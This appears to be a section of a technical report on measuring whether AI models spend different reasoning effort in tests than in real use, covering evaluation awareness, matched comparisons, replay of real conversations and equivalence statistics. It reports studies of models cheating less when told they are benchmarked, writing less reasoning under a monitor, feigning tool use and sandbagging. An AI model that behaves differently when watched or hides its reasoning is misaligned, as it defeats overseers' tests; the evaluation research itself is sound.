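An evaluator can separate the effect of an instruction from the effect of the model's belief about the setting by varying the instruction and the stated setting independently. Each task appears in four versions, which pair one of two instructions ("give only the answer" or "show your work") with one of two statements about the setting ("this figure is for a customer's order" or "this question is part of a benchmark"). The task, format and effort setting stay the same, so difficulty and format can't explain a difference in reasoning length. The table gives invented averages for reasoning tokens.

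| | No test cue | Test cue |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 800 | 840 |
| Show your work | 1,150 | 1,210 |

The test cue adds 40 tokens when the model gives only the answer and 60 when it shows its work, an average of 50. The instruction adds 350 tokens without the cue and 370 with it, an average of 360. Ahmed and colleagues' maths scenario corresponds to comparing the top left cell with the bottom right one. Here that difference is 410 tokens, the sum of the two average effects. But the difference would also be 410 if the cue added 360 tokens and the instruction 50, so the other two cells are needed to tell which is correct.

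The difference between 60 and 40 is the interaction, which shows whether the cue matters more when the model is allowed to write at length. If the interaction is large, the effect of a test cue under one instruction is weak evidence of its effect under another.

The control statement needs as much care as the test cue, because any sentence that makes a task sound important might change the model's behaviour. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) added different framings to 200 harmful requests and measured how often 35 open models complied. Telling the models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 points, while telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. An evaluator who had tried only the grader statement might have attributed the whole drop to evaluation awareness. The control in the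 example therefore mentions a customer's order instead of leaving the space blank.

Format also needs to be either held constant or varied as a third factor, which gives eight versions of each task. Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts in which benchmark and casual formats each appear in both evaluation and deployment contexts. On ordinary transcripts, Gemma 2 9B distinguished tests from real use moderately well, scoring 0.676 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its score fell to 0.508 on the crossed prompts because it had mostly been recognising the format.

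Larger models seem to rely less on format to recognize tests. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. In models with under 5 billion parameters, formatting and artificial-looking inputs made up more than 90% of the reasons given. In models with around 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and in most of the other cases the model recalled a benchmark or inferred the prompt's purpose. These stated reasons may not be the actual ones. If the trend holds, removing exam-style formatting would hide a test from small models more reliably than from the large models that most people use.

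The evaluator should also check whether the cue changed the model's belief at all. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, told models in the system prompt that they were in deployment, and the models still classified between 15% and 55% of interactions as evaluations. The "no test cue" cells would therefore contain many runs in which the model suspects a test, and the average effect of the cue would understate the effect of belief. If the cue affects length only by changing belief,

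effect of belief = effect of the cue ÷ change in the share of runs with that belief.

Suppose the cue raises the share of runs in which the model believes it is in a test from 30% to 80%. The 50 extra tokens then imply an effect of 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100 tokens in the runs whose belief changed. This calculation makes the strong assumption that the cue affects reasoning length only by changing that belief. The word "benchmark" might also lengthen reasoning through its association with training tasks.

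Detecting small effects requires many tasks. If reasoning length varies between repeats as much as cost did in Bai and colleagues' agent runs, then running 100 tasks once in each of the four versions would measure the average effect of the cue to within about 7%. A study of that size would often miss a 5% effect like the one in the table. With 400 tasks, the margin would be a little over 3%. The main measure should be reasoning tokens from the usage data, not visible steps.

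### What experiments on 2026 models measured

Several experiments on newer models changed only what the model knew about the test, but they measured behaviour other than reasoning length. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI, working as agents on long tasks where they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles that called for a safe decision. All six succeeded less often in these evaluations than in comparable situations in production.

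Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their success rates. Telling them what the evaluation was testing made a large difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved performance in opposite directions. Belief may affect reasoning effort in a similar way. A model might reason for longer if it expects the grader to reward thoroughness and less if it expects a test of efficiency, so telling it only that it is being tested might have no effect on average. This is speculation, because the study reports success rates and not reasoning length, but it is a reason to check what a model thinks a test is for before concluding that belief has no effect.

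Merely telling some current models that a task is a test can change their behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude models in an environment that tempted them to take an improper shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1.

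This comparison is close to one row of the two-by-two design, because the instruction stayed the same and only the cue changed. It covers a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. It also measures cheating instead of reasoning effort. Runs that switch from a shortcut to an honest solution probably use a different amount of reasoning, but it isn't obvious whether they use more or less.

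OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. This finding is the closest to a measure of effort, but a monitor is not a test, and the agents may have reasoned less or only disclosed less of their reasoning. None of these experiments isolates how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its effort, so none cleanly replicates the result for GPT-OSS-20B.

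### Longer reasoning can itself lead to recognition

A model that reasons for longer has more opportunities to notice that it is in a test. So if runs in which the model mentions a test are longer than other runs, recognising the test may not have caused the extra reasoning.

Comparing the length of runs that mention a test with those that don't can be misleading, because longer runs have more chances to mention one. For example, a model might have a 5% chance of mentioning a test in every 1,000 reasoning tokens, with no effect on length. The chance of at least one mention is then 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% in a run of 2,000 tokens and 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64% in a run of 20,000. If half of the runs have each length, those that mention a test average about 17,600 tokens and the others about 7,100. The runs with a mention are about 2.5 times as long, even though mentioning a test did not lengthen them.

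Some evidence suggests that reasoning helps models recognise tests. Baek and colleagues compared versions of Qwen3-80B, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 that reason before answering with versions that answer directly. They used 240 prompts, half in the style of AI researchers and half in the style of ordinary users, and told the models that they were helping a real user. The reasoning versions showed more evaluation awareness for all three models, by 9.3 to 30.8 points. Their reasoning identified signs of a test, such as an unusually structured specification, that the other versions explained away as normal. However, the two versions of each model were trained differently, which may explain the gap.

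Nayan and colleagues ran a better controlled comparison and found no such effect. They tested Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The scores for telling tests from real use differed by less than 0.015, and none of the differences was significant. Nayan and colleagues had models classify transcripts of conversations, whereas Baek and colleagues asked models about their own situation. Most of Nayan and colleagues' models were also much smaller than Baek and colleagues'. Reasoning may help only when a model is large enough to draw conclusions from subtle clues, but neither study tested this.

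A small experiment by UK AISI's Model Transparency Team examined how reasoning affects a model's behavior after it receives a clear cue. The team used a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents stating that evaluators like Python code with type hints, which label the kind of data a function uses. Type hints in the model's code were therefore a sign that it was treating a coding problem as a test, whether or not it said so.

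| | Told it was in an evaluation | Told it was in deployment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning encouraged | about 70% | 12% | 58 points |
| Told not to reason | about 25% | about 11% | 14 points |

Reasoning made the same model's tendency to use type hints, the behaviour associated with tests, about four times as strong. The model still used type hints about half the time even when the experimenter regenerated responses until the reasoning no longer mentioned an evaluation. These figures come from an artificially trained model and very explicit prompts, and the effect was much weaker when the prompts were worded differently.

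Training can also make models think more about tests without making their reasoning longer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined versions of its o3 model from different stages of training. In one scenario, where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, the share of runs that contained reasoning about grading or oversight rose steadily, while the total number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant. Longer reasoning therefore can't explain all of the increase.

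An evaluator who compares test runs at max effort with real use at default effort may therefore find more test recognition in the test runs partly because of the effort setting. Matching the settings removes this problem. The evaluator then needs to assign the test cue at random, because sorting finished runs by whether they mention a test would repeat the error in the calculation above.

### How often current models recognise tests

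UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, describes the institute's pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Other published rates are much lower, mainly because they count different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal state reviewed each transcript. A run counted only if the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The audits found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, IAPS's *Evaluation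 Awareness* reports UK AISI test results that separate recognising a test from mentioning it.

| Model and setting | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, UK AISI test | considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% of runs |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic audits | internal awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% of transcripts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI tests | correctly identified evaluations | 80% |
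| Claude Opus 4.6, UK AISI tests | disclosed that it was aware of an evaluation | 2.3% of interactions |
| OpenAI models, sample of ChatGPT use | reasoned about grading or oversight | about 0.03% of replies |

The Opus figures show why searching the reasoning for words like "test" can miss most cases in which a model recognises an evaluation. Opus's predecessor identified fewer evaluations (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%), so an evaluator who relied on disclosure would have concluded that awareness was falling. This problem may get worse as models do more reasoning without writing it down. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit for the models it tested was about 6 minutes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026),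 the technical report on this work, concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

A model that often recognizes safety tests may not recognize ordinary benchmarks as often. During the part of o3's training that OpenAI studied, the share of safety tests in which the model said it was in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, but the share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks. Broader reasoning about grading increased on both, so a coding benchmark may still lead a model to think about hidden tests or a scoring program. A programmer's request can do the same, since real software projects also have tests.

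Even a recognition rate of 96% doesn't show that effort changed. A model can consider whether it is being evaluated, decide that the answer makes no difference and carry on as before. Anthropic's figure of 43% is more informative because it counts only cases where a choice was affected, but that choice could be to refuse a request or avoid a shortcut rather than to reason longer. cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Nayan and colleagues found that different measures of awareness and its effects were only weakly related in open models, with one of 15 correlations significant. A model that underperforms on purpose could also use many tokens or few.

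To estimate how much belief contributes to an effort gap, an evaluator needs the recognition rates in the test (*p*) and in use (*q*), and the ratio *k* of effort with recognition to effort without it on the same tasks. Belief alone would then contribute a factor of

(1 + *p*(*k* − 1)) ÷ (1 + *q*(*k* − 1)).

If *k* is 1, the factor is 1 however often the model recognises a test. If *p* is 96%, *q* is near zero and *k* is 1.2, the factor is 1.19. None of the studies discussed here provides a good estimate of *k*. If the belief that it was being tested caused the entire 41% increase in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, which is unlikely given the instruction to show steps, the factor would be about 1.4. Moving GPT-5.5 from medium to xhigh effort on Du and colleagues' problems multiplied its output tokens by 2.8, so an evaluator with limited time should check the effort setting first.

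A model's belief that it is being tested could still matter more in long agent tasks, where the model has many chances to recognise a test and to decide whether to run another check. An evaluator who suspects this can try to reduce *p* instead of estimating *k*, for example by replaying real conversations, as *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* does.

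## Running a matched comparison of effort

In a matched comparison, a model attempts each task twice, once under test conditions and once under conditions of real use, and the evaluator compares the effort in the two runs. Because the task is the same, a difference in difficulty between benchmark tasks and everyday work can't affect the result. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose the deployment. Decide which product, users and period the result should describe, such as one company's use of Codex over the past two months.
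2. Sample its tasks. Draw requests at random from the logs, including those that failed or that the user abandoned.
3. Write two versions of each task. The use version keeps the user's own message and whatever came before it. The test version presents the same request in the benchmark's format.
4. Fix the model and settings. Both versions need the same model version, effort setting, token limit, tools and harness. An evaluator who also wants to measure the effect of the setting or the harness should change it in separate runs, as in the earlier decomposition of R.
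5. Randomise the order. Toss a coin for each pair to decide which version runs first, and run the two close together so that changes in the provider's service affect both versions equally. Start each run with a fresh copy of the files.
6. Record effort and outcome. Log the fields listed earlier and whether the run succeeded. Whoever grades the results should not know which version produced them.
7. Compare within pairs, using a main measure and a margin chosen before anyone has seen the results.

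### Keeping the two versions equivalent

Random sampling matters because everyday requests vary more than benchmark tasks. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code (18.2% of prompts), followed by creating new code (12.1%). A sample of bug repairs with automated tests would be easier to grade but wouldn't represent these users. Tasks from the same repository tend to resemble one another, so taking one task from each of many repositories is better than taking many tasks from a few.

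The two versions of the task must contain the same information. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran Kimi K3 2,700 times on five software repairs, with 12 different descriptions of each. Cutting a full specification to a short account of what the user needed raised the cost by 29.7% on average, with no measurable effect on the success rate. The average is imprecise (90% interval 5% to 59%), and the increase for individual tasks ranged from 13% to 115%. Users often write shorter descriptions than benchmark authors do, so an evaluator who compared the two might find that the model uses more effort on users' requests and wrongly attribute this to the setting rather than the missing detail. The test version should therefore add headings, a task number or a notice about grading, but no facts about the task.

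Differences in description matter most at the lower effort settings that many people use. In Smékal's experiment, the most expensive description cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest at low effort and 1.61 times as much at max effort.

A few control tasks can reveal whether anything else differs between the two sides. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* compared tidy and untidy versions of six programs, with ten runs of each task on each version. Six of the 33 tasks involved only code that was identical in both versions. On these, Claude used 3.8% more input tokens on the tidy versions, presumably by chance, while across all 33 tasks it used 7.1% fewer. An evaluator comparing effort can similarly run the use version twice on a few dozen tasks and treat one run as the test version. If the ratio of effort between the two runs isn't close to 1, the measurement needs fixing before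 the real comparison.

The use version also has to resemble real use, which is hard to achieve. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) recreated 50 real Claude Code tasks. Each began with the user's actual first message, and another model simulated the user and the tool results from there. They showed the model under test the recreation and the original transcript and asked which was more realistic. A perfect recreation would win half the time, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 even the best single method won less than 20% of the comparisons. A real first message is therefore not enough if the rest of the environment is simulated. Running the agent on real files with real tools avoids much of this problem.

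### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

An evaluator with access to logs can reuse real conversations instead of writing realistic prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes one such method, Deployment Simulation. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 three questions in one conversation. OpenAI removes identifying information, picks one of the questions, say the second, and deletes everything after it. A new model then receives what remains and writes its own answer to the second question. Automated graders count how often the new answers contain each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The resulting rates are forecasts, which OpenAI can check after release by running the same graders on real traffic.

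OpenAI tested Deployment Simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, predicted it in 7 (54%). The advantage is large, but 13 cases are few, and OpenAI made most of the forecasts retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, it fixed the forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

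The forecasts of the rates themselves were less accurate. The median error was a factor of 1.5, and for GPT-5.4 the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. OpenAI predicted that the rate would fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 1.7, but observed 35.2, about 21 times its prediction.

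To find out why, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from chance or from the environment in which the model generated its answers. Differences between this environment and production explained most of the largest errors. According to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the full paper on the method, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environment had matched production perfectly.

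The environment is a problem because OpenAI can copy a conversation exactly but not everything around it. OpenAI suspects the main cause was that the replays used different sampling software from ChatGPT, which it has since corrected. Tools are a more lasting problem because the web pages and files they read may have changed since the original conversation. Calculator hacking happens through a tool, so it may be especially sensitive to such differences.

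For agents, OpenAI didn't want to let an unreleased model act on live systems, so it had another model simulate the tools. It tried this on about 120,000 coding trajectories from its own staff. A third model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had no extra resources, the third model wrongly picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when OpenAI gave the simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services.

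Replayed conversations also contain few signs that they are tests. When GPT-5.2 classified transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional tests, including SWE-Bench and AIME.

### Applying the method to effort

All these results concern rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI says Deployment Simulation could simulate "any deployment-time model property", but its published tests don't cover effort, so using it to compare effort needs separate validation.

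Measuring effort requires a smaller sample than measuring rare misbehaviour, because every run yields a token count. A few hundred pairs may be enough, whereas measuring a behaviour that occurs in 2 of every 100,000 turns requires hundreds of thousands of conversations. But effort may be more sensitive to errors in the replay, because they accumulate over a long trajectory. For example, if the replay leaves out the earlier model's private reasoning, the new model may spend tokens working things out again, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on ARC-AGI-3.

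The most useful part of OpenAI's study for measuring effort is its replay of a model on that model's own conversations. A company can replay last month's requests with the same model and settings and compare the token counts with those in its logs. If the replay uses 30% more tokens, something in the replay differs from the product, and a comparison with a benchmark would include that error. The company should also draw its sample from several recent weeks, because effort may vary within a deployment. OpenAI found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may have contributed.

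*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a cheaper kind of replay for companies with detailed logs. The agent repeats an old investigation with a new model but receives the recorded tool results, so nothing touches a live system. This can show whether the new model reasons for longer at each step, but not whether it would have taken more steps, because the recording contains results only for the calls the original agent made.

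Some companies simulate whole conversations, including the user. For each of four versions of a card delivery agent, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones. The paper acknowledges that this comparison describes differences between the real and simulated conversations but does not establish that the simulated systems behind the agent behave like the real ones. The same limit applies to comparisons of effort, because an agent that always gets a clean answer from a simulated database may need fewer calls than one whose requests sometimes fail.

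### What an outside evaluator can do

Outside evaluators can't sample a provider's private traffic, but they can take real requests from public datasets. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were correct 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Old public chats are a usable but weaker substitute for private data, and OpenAI has checked them only for ordinary chat.

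*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) is a newer source for coding agents. It covers 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public GitHub repositories between May 2025 and September 2026. The logs contain the prompts, tool calls and token use of each step, and include failed sessions. Developers did not have to opt in, because GitHub already displays these logs on public repositories. Each session ran in a fresh sandbox, so its starting point should be easier to recreate than that of a session on a developer's own computer.

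GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the runs in the dataset, so it has little data on Claude Code or Codex users. The model isn't identified in 25.3% of sessions, and the session record often lacks context such as a custom instructions file. An evaluator would also have to check whether the logs record the effort setting. The TraceLab logs described earlier are useful for comparing token counts, but Zhu and colleagues removed the prompts before release, so nobody can rerun the tasks.

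With such data, an outside evaluator can run the whole procedure. They choose recent requests, restore each repository to its state before the agent began work, and remove the later history so that the model can't look up the published fix. They then run both versions of each request through the public product, so the comparison doesn't depend on the provider's records. If a model recorded in the logs is still available, the evaluator can also replay some sessions with it and compare the token counts with the originals.

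Volunteers are another source. Ahlqvist and colleagues, for example, collected Claude Code transcripts from fellows at an AI safety organisation. An evaluator at a company that buys AI services may be able to use the company's own logs, which represent its needs better than any public dataset.

### From token counts to a ratio

For each pair, the evaluator calculates

*d* = ln(test tokens) − ln(use tokens),

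where the tokens are output tokens, including reasoning. If a task takes 15,000 tokens in the test version and 12,000 in the use version, *d* is ln(15,000 ÷ 12,000), or about 0.22. A value of 0 means equal effort. Using twice as many tokens in the test gives 0.69 and using half as many gives −0.69, so opposite differences of the same proportion cancel out. The logarithm also prevents a few very long tasks from dominating the average.

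Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 pairs have a mean *d* of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The ratio for a typical task is e^0.22, or about 1.25, so the model used about 25% more tokens in the test. The standard error of the mean is 0.6 ÷ √200 = 0.042, so the 95% interval for the mean is 0.22 ± 1.96 × 0.042, or 0.14 to 0.30. Converted back to ratios, this is about 1.15 to 1.35, so the true increase is probably between 15% and 35%.

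The assumed standard deviation of 0.6 is plausible for coding agents. When Smékal repeated identical runs, their costs typically varied by a factor of 1.34, or a standard deviation of 0.29 on the log scale. Because *d* is the difference between two runs, chance alone would give it a standard deviation of 0.29 × √2, or 0.41. The code cleanliness study suggests nearly the same figure for a different model and harness, since the largest of ten repeats typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the smallest. The twofold spread that Bai and colleagues found over four repeats implies a slightly higher figure, about 0.48. *TokenCast* (2026) also reports a wide spread between repeats of 48 tasks with GPT-5.4.

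The rest of the 0.6 allows for tasks that respond differently to the test. In the code cleanliness study, for example, the effect of tidy code on input tokens ranged from −47% on one task to +44% on another.

Adding tasks is usually a better use of money than repeating the same ones, because repeats reduce only the chance variation between runs. In this example, running each version four times instead of once would quadruple the cost and lower the standard deviation of *d* from 0.6 to about 0.48, which would reduce the standard error by a fifth. Using four times as many tasks would cost the same and halve the standard error.

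The ratio from the mean of *d* describes a typical task, so it can differ from R, the ratio of mean effort, which reflects the total bill. Suppose one task takes 1,000 tokens in both versions and another takes 40,000 in the test and 20,000 in use. The mean of *d* gives a ratio of 1.41, but the totals are 41,000 and 21,000, so R is 1.95.

An evaluator who cares mainly about cost can test the difference in total tokens directly. *FlowPlan* uses a paired permutation test for this. A computer randomly swaps the two labels within each pair, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times. If the swaps rarely produce a difference as large as the observed one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

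### Why a non-significant difference is not agreement

A comparison that finds no significant difference between test and use does not show that effort is consistent. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call treating a non-significant result as proof of no difference one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. There may be no meaningful difference, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect one. In the example above, an evaluator who ran only 20 pairs and got the same mean of 0.22 would have a 95% interval from 0.94 to 1.65. The difference would not be significant, even though the best estimate would still be that the model uses 25% more tokens in the test. An evaluator who wanted to report agreement could therefore do so by running fewer tasks.

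An equivalence test assumes that effort differs by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The evaluator first sets a margin, such as 10%, within which a difference would not matter. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). One checks whether the data rule out an effort ratio of 1.10 or more, and the other whether they rule out a ratio of 0.91 (1 ÷ 1.10) or less. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the evaluator can report effort consistency within 10%. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the ratio lies entirely between 0.91 and 1.10. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each test allows a 5% error on one side.

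The table applies both kinds of test to invented results, all with a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Pairs | Ratio | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Consistent within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.99 to 1.57 | No | Not shown |
| 200 | 1.25 | 1.16 to 1.34 | Yes | No, the gap exceeds 10% |
| 340 | 1.02 | 0.97 to 1.08 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.05 | Yes | Yes |

With 2,000 pairs, the evaluator can be confident both that a difference exists and that it is too small to matter. With 20 pairs, the data support neither conclusion, so the report should call the result inconclusive.

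### Choosing a margin and a sample size

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect of interest. For a buyer, this might be the smallest cost increase that would change a decision. For someone checking whether a score carries over, it depends on how quickly the score rises with effort. If each doubling of effort adds 5 points, a 10% difference in effort changes the score by about 0.7 points, so a wider margin might be acceptable.

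Evaluators have to choose the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they could pick one that the data already satisfy. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, which needs less memory, performs as well as the original. None had a numerical margin stated in advance.

If there is truly no difference, the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of showing agreement is

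*n* = ((1.645 + 1.282) × SD ÷ ln(1 + margin))².

The 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test, and the 1.282 from the 20% risk of failing to show agreement, split into 10% at each end of the margin. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and a margin of 10%, *n* is (2.927 × 0.6 ÷ 0.0953)², or about 340 pairs. The 200 pairs in the example would have had only about a 45% chance of showing agreement, even if effort had been identical.

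| Standard deviation of *d* | 5% margin | 10% margin | 20% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 (chance variation only) | 605 | 159 | 44 |
| 0.6 | 1,296 | 340 | 93 |
| 0.9 | 2,915 | 764 | 209 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed. A pilot of perhaps 30 pairs can give a rough estimate of the standard deviation before the evaluator commits to the full number.

Singh publishes similar tables for accuracy but uses 0.842 in place of 1.282, which would give 245 pairs here. That calculation leaves out the chance of failing at the other end of the margin, so the chance of showing agreement with 245 pairs is only about 60%. Both formulas also apply only if the true difference is zero. If the model really uses 5% more tokens in the test, showing that the difference is below 10% requires about 1,030 pairs.

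This is affordable for many tasks. A typical run in Smékal's experiment cost $0.12 at low effort and $0.56 at max, so 340 pairs would cost between about $80 and $380. The same number of pairs would cost about $13,000 with a more expensive model and harder tasks, such as Claude Fable 5.1 on the Rails tickets, where each run cost $19 at max.

### Tool calls, limits and the longest runs

A model can use the same number of tokens in both versions and still work differently, so the evaluator should also compare tool calls. If the 200 pairs have a token ratio of 1.25 but the median run makes 14 tool calls in both versions, the additional tokens probably went into longer reasoning between calls, not more checks. If the test version has 18 calls and the use version 14, the evaluator should be able to tell from the trajectories whether the model is running more tests or only reading more files. Simple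 requests may involve no tool calls, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the evaluator should use the difference in counts for these instead of the ratio.

Limits on tokens or turns can hide a gap in effort. If a test run stops at its limit of 20,000 tokens while the use run finishes at 16,000, the true *d* is at least 0.22. Smékal originally stopped runs after 60 turns, which cut off 112 of them. Runs with shorter descriptions reached the limit more often because they took more turns. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of the 112 finished successfully. If either run in a pair reaches the limit, an evaluator should rerun both versions with a higher one. Verma similarly advises basing limits on how much models actually generate instead of keeping an inherited default.

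When users face the same limit, the number of runs that reach it is a result. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no outcomes, ignores pairs where both runs had the same outcome. If only the test run reached the limit in 9 pairs and only the use run did in 2, the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.07, which suggests a difference but doesn't establish one.

*FlowPlan* uses the same test for task success. Here too, a non-significant result doesn't show agreement, and the number of pairs needed depends on how often the two versions differ in outcome. If outcomes differ in 15% of pairs, showing that success rates agree within 5 percentage points takes about 510 pairs, more than the token comparison needs.

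An average can also pass the equivalence test while the longest runs differ greatly. For example, a model might use 5% fewer tokens in the test on nine tasks out of ten and three times as many on the tenth. The mean of *d* would be about 0.06, a ratio of 1.07, which is within the 10% margin. The evaluator should also compare the 90th percentiles of the two versions. To get an interval for their ratio, the evaluator can draw 200 pairs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculate the ratio.，Repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. It will be wide, because only the 20 longest runs in each version lie above the 90th percentile.

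Removing outliers would defeat the purpose of this comparison. The code cleanliness study dropped every run that was more than 50% away from the median for its task, which removed 9.7% of all runs. An evaluator who uses such a filter should also report the results without it.

Testing more measures raises the chance of finding a difference by accident. If an evaluator tests tokens, tool calls, limit hits and the 90th percentile at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. *FlowPlan* corrected for this across its 40 token comparisons with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. An evaluator who claims consistency only if every measure passes its own equivalence test doesn't need this correction, because each added measure makes the claim harder to establish.

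## What effort consistency can and cannot show

A matched comparison gives the evaluator a ratio between the effort a model spends on a task in a test and in real use. The proposal is to treat that ratio as a warning sign: if effort on matched tasks differs between test and use by more than a margin stated in advance, treat the test result as less likely to carry over. In symbols, the claim is that

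P(result fails to carry over | effort differs) > P(result fails to carry over | effort agrees).

To test whether benchmark results are less likely to carry over to real use when reasoning effort differs, the evaluator has to define failure in advance, for example as a success rate in real use more than 5 points below the published score. The claim is true if effort differs more often among results that fail to carry over than among results that hold. A single exception doesn't refute it, because it is a claim about probabilities.

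The check adds little when the cause of a gap is already known. If a developer tested a model at max effort and users get medium, a buyer can see this from the settings and run the model at medium. The check is more useful when effort still differs after the evaluator has matched the settings, limits and harness, because the remaining causes, such as tuning or the model's reaction to a test, are hard to detect any other way.

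### Why an effort gap might predict failure

More effort sometimes raises the score directly, so users who get less of it see worse results. Effort can also be a sign of something else that affects the score. For example, hints for particular benchmark items change how a model works, which may show up in its tokens or tool calls even if effort itself doesn't affect the score.

Measuring effort consistency has the practical advantage of requiring no grading. Every run produces a token count, even when a user asks for program design advice that no automatic test can grade.

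However, an evaluator who has already run matched tasks can often compare the outcomes too, which answers the question directly. For tasks with automatic tests, this is a nearly decisive objection to comparing only effort. In the earlier examples, showing agreement took about 340 pairs for tokens and 510 for success rates, so comparing effort alone saves only a third of the runs. The effort check is therefore mainly worth considering where grading is slow, expensive or unreliable.

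Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the proposal. Research on whether benchmark results transfer has mostly compared scores. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask whether a ranking of agents transfers to deployment. It cites an analysis of six benchmarks in which correlations between the benchmarks' rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. Rankings do fail to transfer, but the analysis doesn't show whether a difference in effort would have predicted the failures.

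*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (Mansouri and Arai, 2026) treats evidence as enough for a decision if the same decision is right for every system that would produce that evidence. The evidence is not enough if a buyer should deploy some of those systems and reject others. In one of the paper's controlled examples, intervals based on benchmark data contained the true value 94.98% of the time for the quantity the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of the time for an unmeasured quantity that mattered in deployment. For effort consistency to show whether a score carries over to real use, all results with that score and an effort ratio near 1 would have to behave alike in use.

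### Four combinations of effort and result

| | Result holds | Result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Effort differs | Claude Fable 5.1 cost twice as much at max on the Rails tickets and solved the same number of runs | GPT-5.6 Luna solved 27% of Rails runs at max and none at medium |
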